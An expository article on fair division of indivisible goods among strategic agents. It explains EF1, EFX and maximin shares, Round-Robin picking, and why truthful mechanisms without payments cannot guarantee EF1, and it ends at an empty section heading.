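# EF1 and EFX Fair Division of Indivisible Goods among Strategic Agents without Money, and the Role of Round-Robin

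## What do EF1 and EFX ask for, and what is a mechanism without money?

Fair division is the study of how to share resources among people who value them differently. The first mathematical work on it, by Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster in the 1940s, dealt with things that can be cut anywhere, such as cake or land. Houses, cars, paintings and seats in a university course are *indivisible goods*, which cannot be split between people. This makes the problem harder, and it is harder still when people may lie about what they value and there are no payments to keep them honest.

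Dividing an estate is the standard case. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) describes two families who used Spliddit, a non-profit website that computes fair divisions. In one family, four brothers had more than 30 pieces of inherited furniture to divide, and in the other, ten siblings had roughly 1,400 items. On Spliddit, each heir spreads 1,000 points over the items, and a program uses the points to decide who gets what. The points have no value outside the calculation, and no money changes hands.

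The people in such a problem are the *agents*, numbered 1 to $n$, and the items are the *goods*, which form a set $M$. An *allocation* $(A_1,\dots,A_n)$ hands every good to exactly one agent, and $A_i$ is agent $i$'s *bundle*. Agent $i$ has a value $v_i(g)\ge 0$ for each good $g$. Her values are *additive* if a bundle is worth the sum of its parts:

$$v_i(S)=\sum_{g\in S}v_i(g).$$

Additive valuations rule out some ordinary preferences, since a second sofa must count for as much as it would alone. Most of the literature accepts this limitation because people can assign a value to each of 30 items, but not to each of the roughly one billion bundles those items form.

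### Why exact fairness fails

Two classical standards come from the theory of divisible resources. An allocation is *envy-free* (EF) if no agent prefers another's bundle to her own, so that $v_i(A_i)\ge v_i(A_j)$ for all $i$ and $j$. It is *proportional* (PROP) if every agent gets at least $1/n$ of her value for all the goods, so that $v_i(A_i)\ge v_i(M)/n$. Envy-freeness implies proportionality, because an agent who prefers none of the $n$ bundles to her own must have at least their average value. The converse holds for two agents but not for three. For example, if one of three agents values four goods at 10, 6, 6 and 8 and receives only the first, she has exactly a third of the total but envies an agent who holds both goods she values at 6.

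When two agents both want a single good, giving it to either one violates both envy-freeness and proportionality. The agent without the good envies the other and has less than half of the total value. Requiring only a percentage of either standard does not help, because that agent has nothing. Throwing the good away would remove the envy, so the theory requires that every good be allocated. Researchers therefore relax the standards by disregarding a good rather than by lowering the requirement by a percentage.

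### Fairness up to a good

Take any two agents $i$ and $j$, where $j$ has received at least one good. An allocation counts as *envy-free up to one good* (EF1) when in every such case

$$v_i(A_i)\ge v_i(A_j\setminus\{g\})\quad\text{for some } g\in A_j.$$

EF1 allows agent $i$ to envy agent $j$ if removing some good from $j$'s bundle $A_j$ eliminates the envy. The best good to remove is always the one $i$ likes most. An allocation is *envy-free up to any good* (EFX) if the envy disappears whichever good $g\in A_j$ is removed, so it is enough to check the good $i$ likes least. EF1 is easy to achieve when agents are honest, for example by having them take turns picking goods, but the existence of EFX allocations is a much harder question.

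An example from *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, a 2022 survey by Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, shows how EF1 and EFX differ. The numbers come from the survey, but the names of the heirs and goods are invented.

| | car | desk | lamp | mirror | clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Cleo | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No division of these five goods is proportional, so none is envy-free. Cleo reaches a third of her total only with the car or with all four other goods. If she takes those four, Ann or Ben gets nothing. If she takes the car, Ann needs three of the remaining goods and Ben needs two, but only four are left.

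Now Ann gets the lamp and the mirror, Ben the desk and the clock, and Cleo the car. Ann values her own bundle at 4 and Ben's at 9. Removing the clock lowers Ben's bundle to 3 for her and ends her envy, but removing the desk lowers it only to 6 and does not. Her envy of Cleo ends when the car is removed, and neither Ben nor Cleo envies anyone. The allocation is therefore EF1 but not EFX. Swapping Ann's lamp for Ben's clock makes it EFX. Ann then values her bundle at 8 and no longer envies Ben. Ben values his bundle at 10 and Ann's at 12, but removing either of her goods lowers her bundle to 7 or less for him.

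Some authors, including Caragiannis and colleagues, apply the EFX test only to goods that the envious agent values positively. The strict version also includes goods she values at 0, which can change whether an allocation is EFX. Suppose Ann has nothing and Ben has a car worth 15 to her and a broken chair worth 0. Removing the chair does not reduce her envy, so the allocation fails the strict test. It passes the lenient test because only the car counts, and removing it eliminates her envy. Below, EFX means the strict version unless stated otherwise.

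### Approximations, shares and how they relate

When EF1 fails, one can still measure by how much. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an allocation is *$\alpha$-EF1* if, for every pair $i,j$ with $A_j\neq\emptyset$, some good $g\in A_j$ satisfies

$$v_i(A_i)\ge\alpha\cdot v_i(A_j\setminus\{g\}).$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is EF1 itself, and α-EFX works the same way with every good in place of some good. A second fallback compares an agent with the whole rather than with her neighbours. An allocation is *proportional up to one good* (PROP1) if every agent either has her $n$th already or would reach it with one more good:

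$$v_i(A_i\cup\{g\})\ge \frac{v_i(M)}{n}\quad\text{for some } g\in M\setminus A_i.$$

*Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) applies these two measures to the outcomes that strategic agents produce.

The last notion generalises the children's rule that one cuts and the other chooses. Let agent $i$ sort the goods into $n$ bundles, knowing that everyone else will choose before her. The most she can make sure of is her *maximin share*,

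$$\mu_i=\max_{(B_1,\dots,B_n)}\;\min_{k}\,v_i(B_k),$$

and an allocation is *MMS* if $v_i(A_i)\ge\mu_i$ for every agent. In the example above Ann's maximin share is 6, which she can secure with the car in one bundle, the clock in another and the rest in the third. The first division gave her 4, two thirds of that. The second gave her 8. With three or more agents, some instances have no MMS allocation at all.

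For additive values the notions line up as follows:

$$\text{EF}\Rightarrow\text{EFX}\Rightarrow\text{EF1}\Rightarrow\text{PROP1},\qquad \text{EF}\Rightarrow\text{PROP}\Rightarrow\text{MMS}.$$

Most of these steps are immediate, but the one from EF1 to PROP1 takes a short calculation. Let $h$ be agent $i$'s value for the best good outside her bundle. Under EF1, every other bundle is worth at most $v_i(A_i)+h$ to her. Summing her values for all $n$ bundles gives $v_i(M)\le n\,v_i(A_i)+(n-1)h$. Dividing by $n$ shows that adding the good worth $h$ to her bundle would give her at least her proportional share.

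The implications do not hold in reverse, and a complaint from a Spliddit user shows why this matters. The user entered three people and five goods, with each person assigning 200 points to every good. Spliddit's program at the time gave one person three goods and the others one each. Any split of five goods into three bundles leaves some bundle with at most one good, so each person's maximin share is 200 and the allocation satisfied MMS. It also satisfied PROP1, since a second good would bring a person with one good to 400, above a third of 1,000. But that person would still value the largest bundle at 400 after one good was removed, twice the value of their own, so the allocation was only 1/2-EF1. EF1 requires a split of two, two and one here, which fits the user's sense that something had gone wrong.

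Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis (2018), in *Comparing Approximate Relaxations of Envy-Freeness*, worked out how much of each notion survives under the others:

- EF1 guarantees no fraction of EFX. Let two agents both value three goods at $V$, 1 and 1, and give one of them the first two. The other agent's envy vanishes with the removal of the big good, but the removal of the small one leaves her with 1 against $V$, and $V$ can be as large as one likes.
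- EF1 guarantees an $n$th of the maximin share and in general no more. EFX guarantees two thirds of it for two or three agents, and at least 4/7 for four or more.
- MMS guarantees no fraction of EF1 once there are three agents. An agent who values four goods at 1, 1, 0 and a tiny $\varepsilon$ has a maximin share of only $\varepsilon$. She can therefore receive the $\varepsilon$ good while somebody else takes both of the goods worth 1.

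With two agents, however, every MMS allocation is EFX, at least in the version of EFX where only goods of positive value are removed.

EF1 and EFX were both studied before they had those names. *On Approximately Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Lipton, Markakis and colleagues, 2004) gives an algorithm that bounds envy by the most that a single good can add to an agent's value, which for additive values amounts to EF1. *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2011) formally states the condition as envy bounded by a single good and introduces the maximin share, with an application to assigning course schedules to students. *Near Fairness in Matroids* (Gourvès, Monnot and Tlilane, 2014) defines the stricter condition, EFX, as "near envy-freeness". Its setting also allows limits on what may be handed out, such as a national museum that will lend its branches only so many statues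 and so many paintings. The name EFX dates from the 2016 conference version of the paper by Caragiannis and colleagues. Popular accounts, including the University of Illinois' *The Mathematics of Impossible Fairness* (2026), credit the 2016 paper alone.

### Reports, true values and payments

These definitions use the true values $v_i$, but whoever runs the division, such as a website or a court, sees only what the agents declare. Agent $i$'s *report* $b_i$ is the list of values she claims to have, and $b_{-i}$ denotes everyone else's reports. A *mechanism without money* is a rule $f$ that turns the reports $b=(b_1,\dots,b_n)$ into an allocation without collecting or making payments. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2021), in *Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents*, use the term "mechanism" rather than "algorithm" to stress that the input may be false. Agent $i$'s utility is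 her true value for the bundle she receives, $v_i(f_i(b))$.

Mechanisms usually discourage lying with payments. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 150 to Ann and 100 to Ben. If both bid honestly, Ann wins and pays 100. Ben could win by bidding 160, but he would then pay 150 for something worth 100 to him. Ann cannot lower her price by bidding less, because the price is Ben's bid. If the highest bidder still won but paid nothing, both would bid the largest number allowed, and the bids would no longer show who values the painting more.

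Heirs could hold an auction, but it would favour the one with the most cash, and universities do not sell seats in popular courses. Payments on that scale would often defeat the purpose of the division. A milder proposal is a subsidy, in which an outside sponsor pays some agents a little on top of their bundles so that nobody envies anybody. If Ann gets the painting, any payment to Ben between 100 and 150 achieves this. Brustle and colleagues proved in 2020 that, with the right allocation, no agent needs to receive more than the highest value anyone places on a single good. But someone still has to provide the money, and because Ben must be paid at least what he says the painting is worth to him, he has a reason to claim it is worth 149.

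Without payments, honesty has to come from the allocation rule itself. A mechanism is *truthful* if no agent can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report:

$$v_i\big(f_i(v_i,b_{-i})\big)\ \ge\ v_i\big(f_i(b_i,b_{-i})\big)\quad\text{for all } i,\ b_i,\ b_{-i}.$$

Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve. For example, a rule that gives the entire estate to the eldest child, regardless of the reports, is truthful. Combining truthfulness with fairness is difficult.

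If a mechanism is not truthful, an allocation that is fair according to the reported values may be unfair according to the true ones. Suppose Ann values four goods at 10, 10, 1 and 1 but reports them as equal, and the mechanism gives her the last two and Ben the first two. By her report, she does not envy Ben. But her true value for her own bundle is 2, and her true value for Ben's is 10 even after removing a good, so the allocation is only 1/5-EF1.

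Ann might have done better with another report, in which case she would not have stuck to this one. A report $b_i$ is a *best response* to $b_{-i}$ if no other report would give agent $i$ a bundle of higher true value. A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a set of reports, one for each agent, in which every report is a best response to the rest. "Pure" means that each agent submits one definite report instead of randomising. In a truthful mechanism, it is always an equilibrium for every agent to report truthfully. In other mechanisms, the equilibrium reports may bear little relation to the agents' true values. In the painting example, if reports are capped at 1,000 and ties are broken in Ann's favour, it is an equilibrium for both agents to report 1,000, whatever their true values for the painting.

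Some fairness guarantees for honest agents also hold at equilibrium. Suppose a mechanism gives every honest agent her maximin share no matter what the others report. In an equilibrium, each agent does at least as well as she would by being honest, so she gets at least her maximin share in true values, even if every report is a lie. The same holds for any threshold that depends only on the agent's own values. This argument does not work for EF1 and EFX, because they compare an agent's bundle with other agents' bundles. If Ann reported honestly, her envy would stay within one good. Her best response gives her a bundle worth at least as much to her, but it may also make Ben's bundle more attractive to her, so her envy may exceed that limit.

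An agent can work out a best response only if she has a good idea of what the others will report, and opinions differ on how often she does. Caragiannis and colleagues do not regard manipulation as a major issue on Spliddit, where people submit their points in private and do not fully know each other's preferences. The 2021 paper by Amanatidis and colleagues gives divorce settlements as a natural setting for strategic reports. It is easier to believe that agents can predict each other's reports there, because after twenty years of marriage each spouse knows quite well which items the other wants.

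## How does Round-Robin work, and why is it EF1 when agents are honest?

Round-Robin is the formal name for taking turns. It runs as follows.

1. Someone fixes an order of the agents, say $1,2,\dots,n$, before the agents have reported anything.
2. Agent 1 receives the good she ranks highest, agent 2 the good she ranks highest among those left, and so on down to agent $n$. This is one round.
3. Agent 1 starts the next round, and the rounds continue in the same order until no goods remain. The last round may stop partway.

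If an agent ranks two goods equally, a fixed rule such as alphabetical order breaks the tie. In the *reporting version*, every agent submits her whole ranking in advance and a program makes the picks. In the *turn-by-turn version*, the agents pick live and see all earlier picks. Honest agents get the same bundles in both versions.

Here is the reporting version for the estate of Ann, Ben and Cleo, in that order, with alphabetical tie-breaking.

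| Turn | Agent | Goods left, with the agent's values | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | car 15, clock 6, desk 3, lamp 2, mirror 2 | car |
| 2 | Ben | clock 7, desk 5, lamp 5, mirror 5 | clock |
| 3 | Cleo | desk 3, lamp 3, mirror 3 | desk |
| 4 | Ann | lamp 2, mirror 2 | lamp |
| 5 | Ben | mirror 5 | mirror |

Ann values her own bundle at 17, Ben values his at 12, and Cleo values hers at 3. Ann envies nobody, and Ben values Ann's bundle at 12, the same as his own. Cleo envies both of the others because she values Ann's bundle at 23 and Ben's at 6. She would value Ann's bundle at only 3 without the car, and Ben's at only 3 without the clock, so removing one item from each ends her envy. The allocation is therefore EF1, although Cleo gets only half of her maximin share of 6.

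### The EF1 proof

The same holds for any additive values. Let $i$ be an honest agent who picks goods $a_1,\dots,a_k$, in that order, and let $j$ be any other agent, who picks $b_1,\dots,b_q$, in that order. Each of them picks once per round, except that the last round may end before one of them has a turn, so $q\le k+1$.

When $i$ makes her $r$th pick, the good $b_{r+1}$ is still available, because $j$ takes it only in the next round. Agent $i$ takes her favourite among the goods left, so $v_i(a_r)\ge v_i(b_{r+1})$. Adding this up over the rounds gives

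$$v_i(A_j\setminus\{b_1\})=\sum_{r=1}^{q-1}v_i(b_{r+1})\ \le\ \sum_{r=1}^{q-1}v_i(a_r)\ \le\ v_i(A_i).$$

Removing $j$'s first pick therefore ends any envy $i$ has towards $j$. This is the argument in the 2026 paper by Amanatidis and colleagues. The 2022 survey by Amanatidis and colleagues reaches the same conclusion by treating everything after $j$'s first pick as a fresh run of Round-Robin, in which $i$ goes before $j$ in every round.

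An agent $i$ who picks before $j$ in every round also has $v_i(a_r)\ge v_i(b_r)$, so she does not envy $j$. The first picker therefore envies nobody, and every other agent can envy only those ahead of her in the order.

The EF1 proof requires only that each agent picks once per round, so it covers every *recursively balanced* picking sequence, in which the order may change from one round to the next. One example is *balanced alternation*, which reverses the order in every other round, so three agents pick in the order 1, 2, 3, then 3, 2, 1, and so on. Under balanced alternation, the first picker can be envious. If two agents both value four goods at 10, 9, 9 and 1, the first picker gets the goods worth 10 and 1, and the second gets both 9s.

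Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2025) showed in *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences* that no fixed sequence guarantees EF1 unless it is recursively balanced. If a sequence is not recursively balanced, at some point one agent has had at least two more turns than another. Suppose both agents value every good picked up to that point at 1 and every later good at 0, and ties are broken so that everyone takes the goods in the listed order. The agent with fewer turns then has at least two fewer valuable goods than the other, so she still envies the other agent after one good is removed from that agent's bundle.

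The proof uses only agent $i$'s own choices, so $i$'s guarantee holds whether or not $j$ is honest. It also compares goods one pair at a time, so the guarantee holds for any additive values that fit $i$'s ranking. *Best of Both Worlds* (Freeman, Shah and Vaish, 2020) discusses this stronger property under the name SD-EF1, where SD stands for stochastic dominance.

### Why it is not EFX

Suppose two agents both value goods $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 10, 2 and 1. The first picker gets $a$ and $c$, and the second gets $b$. Removing $a$ ends the second agent's envy, but removing $c$ leaves a bundle she values at 10, while she values her own at 2, so the allocation is not EFX. Because the value of $a$ can be arbitrarily large, neither Round-Robin nor EF1 guarantees any fixed fraction of EFX.

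If the second agent picked twice in a row, she would get $b$ and $c$, and the allocation would be EFX. But if we add a fourth good worth 1, no recursively balanced sequence gives an EFX allocation. Each agent gets two goods, so whoever holds $a$ also holds another good. Removing that other good leaves a bundle worth 10, while the other agent's bundle is worth at most 3.

### What it costs to pick late

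Besides envying other agents, an agent might compare her bundle with what she would have received in another position in the picking order. In the example above, Ann gets a bundle worth 17 if she goes first, but only the desk, worth 3, if the order is Cleo, Ben, Ann.

*Position Fair Mechanisms Allocating Indivisible Goods* (Mahara, Mizutani and colleagues, 2024) shows that with two or three agents, this loss is never more than one good. That is, an agent values her bundle from one position at least as much as her bundle from any other position with its best good removed. This guarantee fails with four agents, as the following values show.

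| | $g_1$ | $g_2$ | $g_3$ | $g_4$ | $g_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, agent 1 takes $g_1$ and later $g_5$, which are worth 15 to her in total. In the reverse order, agent 4 takes $g_2$ and agent 3 takes $g_1$. Agent 2's favourite is now gone, so she takes $g_5$, and agent 1 is left with $g_4$. Agent 1 values $g_4$ at 1, while her bundle from the first order was worth 5 to her even without $g_1$.

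Such chains of displaced choices grow with the number of agents. With $n$ agents and enough rounds, the loss can reach at least $\lfloor \log_2 n \rfloor$ goods, or 9 for 1,000 agents. Mahara and colleagues also designed an EF1 mechanism that limits the loss to one good for any number of agents. In each round it matches all agents to goods at once, so that the order doesn't affect which goods leave the pool in that round.

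The advantage of picking first can fade when there are many goods. *Closing Gaps in Asymptotic Fair Division* (2020) shows that when agents' values are independent random draws, Round-Robin gives a fully envy-free allocation with high probability once the number of goods reaches the order of $n\log n/\log\log n$. A rival who picks before agent $i$ gains one extra good at the start. After that, agent $i$'s pick in each round tends to be worth more to her than the rival's next pick, and over many rounds these gains outweigh the value of the extra good. The result does not carry over to agents who all have the same values, because the first picker's bundle is then always worth at least as much as anyone else's, however many goods there are.

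### Drawing the order at random

An obvious remedy is to choose the order uniformly at random. Every outcome is still EF1, and each honest agent has an expected value of at least her proportional share, $v_i(M)/n$. An honest agent who picks at turn $t$ of the whole sequence gets a good she values at least as much as her $t$th favourite, since at most $t-1$ goods are gone. She is equally likely to have each of the $n$ positions in the order, so she expects at least $1/n$ of the value of her $n$ favourite goods from the first round, at least $1/n$ of the value of the next $n$ from the second, and so on. Summing over the rounds gives the bound.

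An agent can envy another in expectation even though all agents face the same lottery. *Random Serial Dictatorship is $\sqrt{2}$-Envy-Free* (Connor, Dupré la Tour et al., 2026) gives an example with three agents and three goods, restated here with round numbers. Ann values $a$ at 100 and $b$ at 99, Ben values $b$ at 100 and $a$ at 99, and Cleo values $a$ at 100 and $c$ at 99. All other values are 0.

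Over the six possible orders, Ann gets $a$ three times, $b$ once and $c$ twice, for an average of 66.5. Ben gets $b$ five times and $c$ once, which Ann values at 82.5 on average. Ben does well because Cleo does not want his favourite good, but she does want Ann's. Ann could not get the same result by copying Ben's ranking, because she and Ben would then compete for $b$.

Connor and colleagues measure such envy by the *envy ratio*, the largest possible ratio between an agent's expected value for another agent's bundle and her expected value for her own. The ratio is at most 2 when each agent receives one good. To prove this, we can pair each order in which Ann is ahead of Ben with the order in which the two have swapped places. When Ann is ahead, she likes her own good at least as much as Ben's. When Ben is ahead, he chooses from the same goods that Ann chose from in the paired order, so his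 good is worth no more to her than the good she chose then. Over the two orders, Ben's goods are therefore worth at most twice as much to her as the good she got when she was ahead. With a much longer proof, Connor and colleagues lowered the bound to $\sqrt2\approx1.414$, which matches the worst examples.

With several rounds, the ratio depends on how often the lot is drawn:

- If one random order applies to all rounds, the ratio is between 3/2 and $1+1/\sqrt2\approx1.707$. The exact value was still unknown in July 2026.
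- If each round has a new random order, the ratio is exactly $\sqrt2$. Every outcome remains EF1, because the sequence is still recursively balanced.

The example behind the 3/2 has two rounds and many agents besides Ann and Ben. Ann and Ben want only $x$, $y$ and $z$, each worth about 1 to them. Both like $x$ best, but Ann's second choice is $y$ and Ben's is $z$. The other agents first take goods that neither Ann nor Ben wants, and their next choice is $y$. If Ben picks before Ann, he takes $x$, she takes $y$, and he takes $z$ in the second round. If Ann picks before Ben, she takes $x$ and he takes $z$, but another agent almost always takes $y$ before her second turn. Ann gets one good she wants in either case, while Ben gets two in the first case and one in the second, an average of 3/2.

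Freeman and colleagues constructed a lottery over allocations that is exactly envy-free in expectation and EF1 in every outcome, but achieving both takes a more elaborate procedure than Round-Robin.

### Which order is the fairest?

All recursively balanced sequences guarantee EF1, so Celine and colleagues compared them by two other measures. One was the value that the worst-off agent receives. For each sequence, they asked how many times larger this value could be under another recursively balanced sequence with the same first round. The largest possible factor is the smaller of the number of rounds and $\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor+1$ for every sequence, so this measure does not distinguish between them.

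They do differ on maximin shares, the other measure, and Round-Robin is among the worst. Suppose Cleo picks last of three agents and there are five goods. She values two of them at 10 each and the other three at 1 each. Her maximin share is 3, because she could put each large good in its own bundle and the three small ones together. Under Round-Robin, the others take the two large goods before her only turn, so she gets 1, a third of that share. If she also picked first in the second round, with Ben after her, she would get 2. On the values in the first table, the same change would give her the desk and the lamp, worth 6, her full maximin share. Ann would keep the car, and Ben the clock and the mirror.

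In general, a sequence does best by this measure if the agent who picks last in the first round picks first in every later round. With three agents and nine goods, this guarantees each agent 3/7 of her maximin share, compared with 1/3 under Round-Robin. The difference shrinks as the number of goods grows. For two agents, the guarantee is 2/3 with four goods but only 10/19 with twenty, while Round-Robin guarantees 1/2 in both cases. Balanced alternation, which Harvard Business School uses to assign courses, looks fairer than Round-Robin but has the same worst-case guarantee once there are at least $3n-1$ goods, because the agent who picks last in the first round picks last again in the third.

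### Why people use it

Round-Robin remains the most widely studied of these sequences, and its appeal is practical. Agents only need to rank the goods, which is easier than assigning each a value, and in the turn-by-turn version they reveal only their picks. The procedure is also fast because it takes one pick per good. The ten siblings with 1,400 items would each have 140 turns. It also resembles familiar methods such as sports drafts.

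Because Round-Robin uses only rankings, it ignores how strongly agents feel, and its allocation can be worse for every agent than another one. Suppose Ann values four goods at 10, 9, 3 and 2, and Ben values them at 100, 5, 4 and 3. If Ann goes first, she gets the first and third goods, worth 13 to her, and Ben gets the other two, worth 8 to him. Both would be better off if Ben had the first good, worth 100 to him, and Ann had the other three, worth 14 to her.

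Picking honestly is not always in an agent's interest. If Ann likes the car most but knows that nobody else wants it, she can take the clock first and the car later.

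## Why can no truthful mechanism guarantee EF1 without money?

Round-Robin rewards that kind of move, so we need a different rule to get both truthfulness and EF1. Under *serial dictatorship*, the agents choose once each, in a fixed order, and each takes everything she wants from what is left. This rule is truthful because an agent who reports her wishes honestly gets every remaining good she wants. But if Ann chooses first and values every good at least a little, she takes the whole estate and Ben gets nothing, so the rule is not EF1.

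Few truthful mechanisms are also efficient. An allocation is *Pareto optimal* if no other allocation makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Halpern, Psomas and Zhang (2026), in *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations*, credit Schummer with proving in 1996 that only serial dictatorship is both truthful and Pareto optimal. For two agents with additive values, this is slightly too strong. If no two bundles are worth the same to an agent, a mechanism that gives Ben the good Ann likes least and Ann all the others is also truthful and Pareto optimal, though hardly fairer than serial dictatorship.

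In 2004, Lipton and colleagues proved that no truthful mechanism can always make the largest envy as small as possible, even if the mechanism need not be efficient. They also proved that no truthful mechanism finds an envy-free allocation whenever one exists. Their example, restated here in points out of 1,000, has two large goods and 100 eggs. Ann values a piano at 450, a painting at 350 and each egg at 2. Ben values the painting at 450, the piano at 350 and each egg at 2. Both need at least 500 points to be free of envy, so Ann must get the piano and between 25 and 75 eggs.

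Suppose a mechanism splits the eggs evenly. Ann can then report 398 for the piano and 402 for the painting. Every envy-free allocation for these reports still gives her the piano. If she got the painting, she would need 49 eggs, and the piano and the other 51 eggs would give Ben only 452 points, too few to prevent his envy. But the reports also imply that she needs 51 eggs with the piano, so she gains at least one egg by misreporting. A mechanism can prevent this only by giving Ann nearly all the eggs that Ben can spare, and then Ben can gain by misreporting in the same way.

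This argument does not rule out EF1, because EF1 allows any split of the eggs as long as each agent gets one large good. Ruling out EF1 requires knowing what every truthful mechanism looks like.

### The form of every truthful mechanism for two agents

*Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2017) characterizes truthful mechanisms for two agents with additive values. It shows that every truthful mechanism that is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same allocation for the same reports, and hands out all the goods is a *picking-exchange mechanism*. Before anybody reports, such a mechanism sorts the goods into some that Ann picks from, some that Ben picks from, some that Ann owns and some that Ben owns.

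- **Picking.** The mechanism has a fixed menu of bundles made from the goods that Ann picks from. She gets the bundle on the menu that she values most, and Ben gets the rest of those goods. The same happens with the roles reversed for the goods that Ben picks from.
- **Exchange.** The mechanism has a fixed list of possible swaps between goods that Ann owns and goods that Ben owns. It carries out a swap if both gain, and never if either would lose.

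In an example with five goods, Ann can choose either the sofa alone or the lamp and mirror together from her menu. Ann owns the clock, Ben owns the desk, and the only possible swap is the clock for the desk.

| | sofa | lamp | mirror | clock | desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Ann prefers the lamp and the mirror, worth 7 to her, so Ben gets the sofa. Both gain from the swap, so Ann ends up with the lamp, the mirror and the desk, and Ben with the sofa and the clock.

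Neither Ann nor Ben can do better by lying. Ann chooses from a menu that Ben's report cannot change, so she does best by choosing what she really prefers. In the exchange, she can only accept or refuse fixed terms. Since her values are additive and her choice from the menu does not affect the exchange, she cannot gain by giving up value in one part to improve the other.

Proving that no other truthful mechanisms exist is much harder. The long proof relies on the notion of control, which also explains why EF1 fails.

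### Controlling goods

An agent *strongly desires* a set of goods if each good in it is worth more to her than all the goods outside the set combined. She *controls* the set if she gets all of it whenever she strongly desires it, whatever the other agent reports.

Suppose that for some pair of reports, both agents strongly desire a set $S$ and a truthful mechanism gives all of it to Ann. Then Ann must control $S$. First, let Ben change his report to anything else. If the new report got him even one good from $S$, he would have gained by submitting it in the original situation, where he had nothing from $S$ and preferred any one good in it to everything he had. So Ann still gets all of $S$. Now let Ann switch to any other report in which she strongly desires $S$. If she then missed a good from $S$, she would gain by going back to her old report, which gets her the whole set. Truthfulness rules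 this out, so she again gets all of $S$.

It follows that each good is controlled by one of the two agents. For example, when both strongly desire the painting, whichever agent gets it controls it.

This alone rules out even approximate proportionality. Suppose Ann controls the painting. She values it at 10 and nine other goods at 1 each, while Ben values the painting at 1,000,000 and the others at 1 each. Ann gets the painting, so Ben gets at most 9 of his 1,000,009 points. If Ben got the painting and Ann got the other goods, she would have 9 of her 19 points, nearly half.

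EF1 allows this outcome, because Ben's envy ends when the painting is removed. Now suppose Ann controls both the painting and the piano, she strongly desires the pair, and each is worth a million to Ben. Ann gets both. Even after one is removed, Ben values the other far more than everything he has, so EF1 fails. His goods are also worth only a tiny fraction of his maximin share, which is about a million. A truthful mechanism that guarantees EF1, or any fixed fraction of EF1 or of the maximin share, therefore cannot let an agent control two goods.

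Few picking-exchange mechanisms meet this condition. Every bundle on a menu must be a single good, because Ann could secure a larger bundle by valuing it highly enough. She cannot own two goods, because she could refuse any swap that took them from her. She also cannot own one good and pick from a menu, because she could keep the good she owns and add one from the menu. With three or more goods, the mechanism must therefore divide the goods in advance into a list for Ann and a list for Ben, one of which may be empty. Each agent gets their favourite good from their own list, and the other agent gets the rest of that list.

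### Why EF1 fails from five goods on

With five or more goods, at least one of the lists, say Ann's, contains three or more. She gets one good from it, and Ben gets at least two, as well as his favourite from his own list. Suppose Ann values every good on her list and Ben's favourite from his list at 1, and everything else at almost nothing. Her bundle is worth about 1 to her. Ben's is worth at least 3 to her, and still at least 2 when one good is removed. If Ben's list is empty, Ann's list contains all the goods, and Ben gets at least four of them. Both allocations violate EF1.

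With four goods, the mechanism guarantees EF1 if each list contains two. Ann gets her favourite from her own list and the good that Ben rejected from his. Without the good Ben chose, his bundle contains only the good Ann rejected, so she no longer envies him. No other division of four goods into two lists guarantees EF1.

EFX already fails with four goods. Each agent gets two, so the four-good example that ruled out EFX for Round-Robin applies here too. Padala and Gujar (2021) proved the same point without the characterisation in *Mechanism Design without Money for Fair Allocations*, by finding a four-good instance in which every EFX allocation gives one agent a reason to lie.

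The violations of EF1 get worse as the number of goods grows. If the longer list has $k\ge 3$ goods, the agent who picks from it can be left with only $1/(k-1)$ of the other's bundle after the best good is removed. Lists of equal or nearly equal length are therefore best. They make the mechanism α-EF1 with

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{\lceil m/2\rceil-1}$$

for $m\ge 4$ goods, and no deterministic truthful mechanism that hands out everything does better. The fraction is 1/2 for five or six goods and 1/14 for thirty.

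### How the maximin-share guarantee shrinks

If one of two honest agents divides the goods and the other chooses, both get their full maximin share. This mechanism is not truthful, because a divider who knows what the other wants can gain by dividing the goods unevenly. *On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis, 2016) proposes a truthful alternative in which one agent takes her favourite good and the other gets the rest.

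Ben always gets his maximin share, because Ann picks only one good and so leaves a bundle intact in any division of the goods into two bundles. In any such division, one bundle contains at most $\lfloor m/2\rfloor$ goods, none worth more to Ann than the good she picked. She therefore gets at least $1/\lfloor m/2\rfloor$ of her maximin share, and exactly that fraction when all goods are worth the same to her. Ann's guarantee is 1/2 with four goods and 1/5 with ten.

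The 2016 paper also showed, by comparing six pairs of reports, that no truthful mechanism guarantees more than 1/2 of the maximin share when there are four or more goods. It left open whether any mechanism does better than Ann's single pick when there are more goods. The form with two lists shows that none does. Suppose both agents have a list, and Ann's has $k$ goods and is at least as long as Ben's. She may value each good on her list at 1, Ben's favourite from his list at $k$, and everything else at almost nothing. Her maximin share is then at least $k$, but she gets a bundle worth about 1. Since $k$ is at least $\lfloor m/2\rfloor$, she gets at most about $1/\lfloor m/2\rfloor$ of her share.

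The same characterisation settled another question from 2016 by showing that a truthful mechanism cannot use the agents' exact values to improve its guarantee. A mechanism with two lists depends only on which good each agent likes best on her own list, so rankings are enough.

### Weaker versions of EF1

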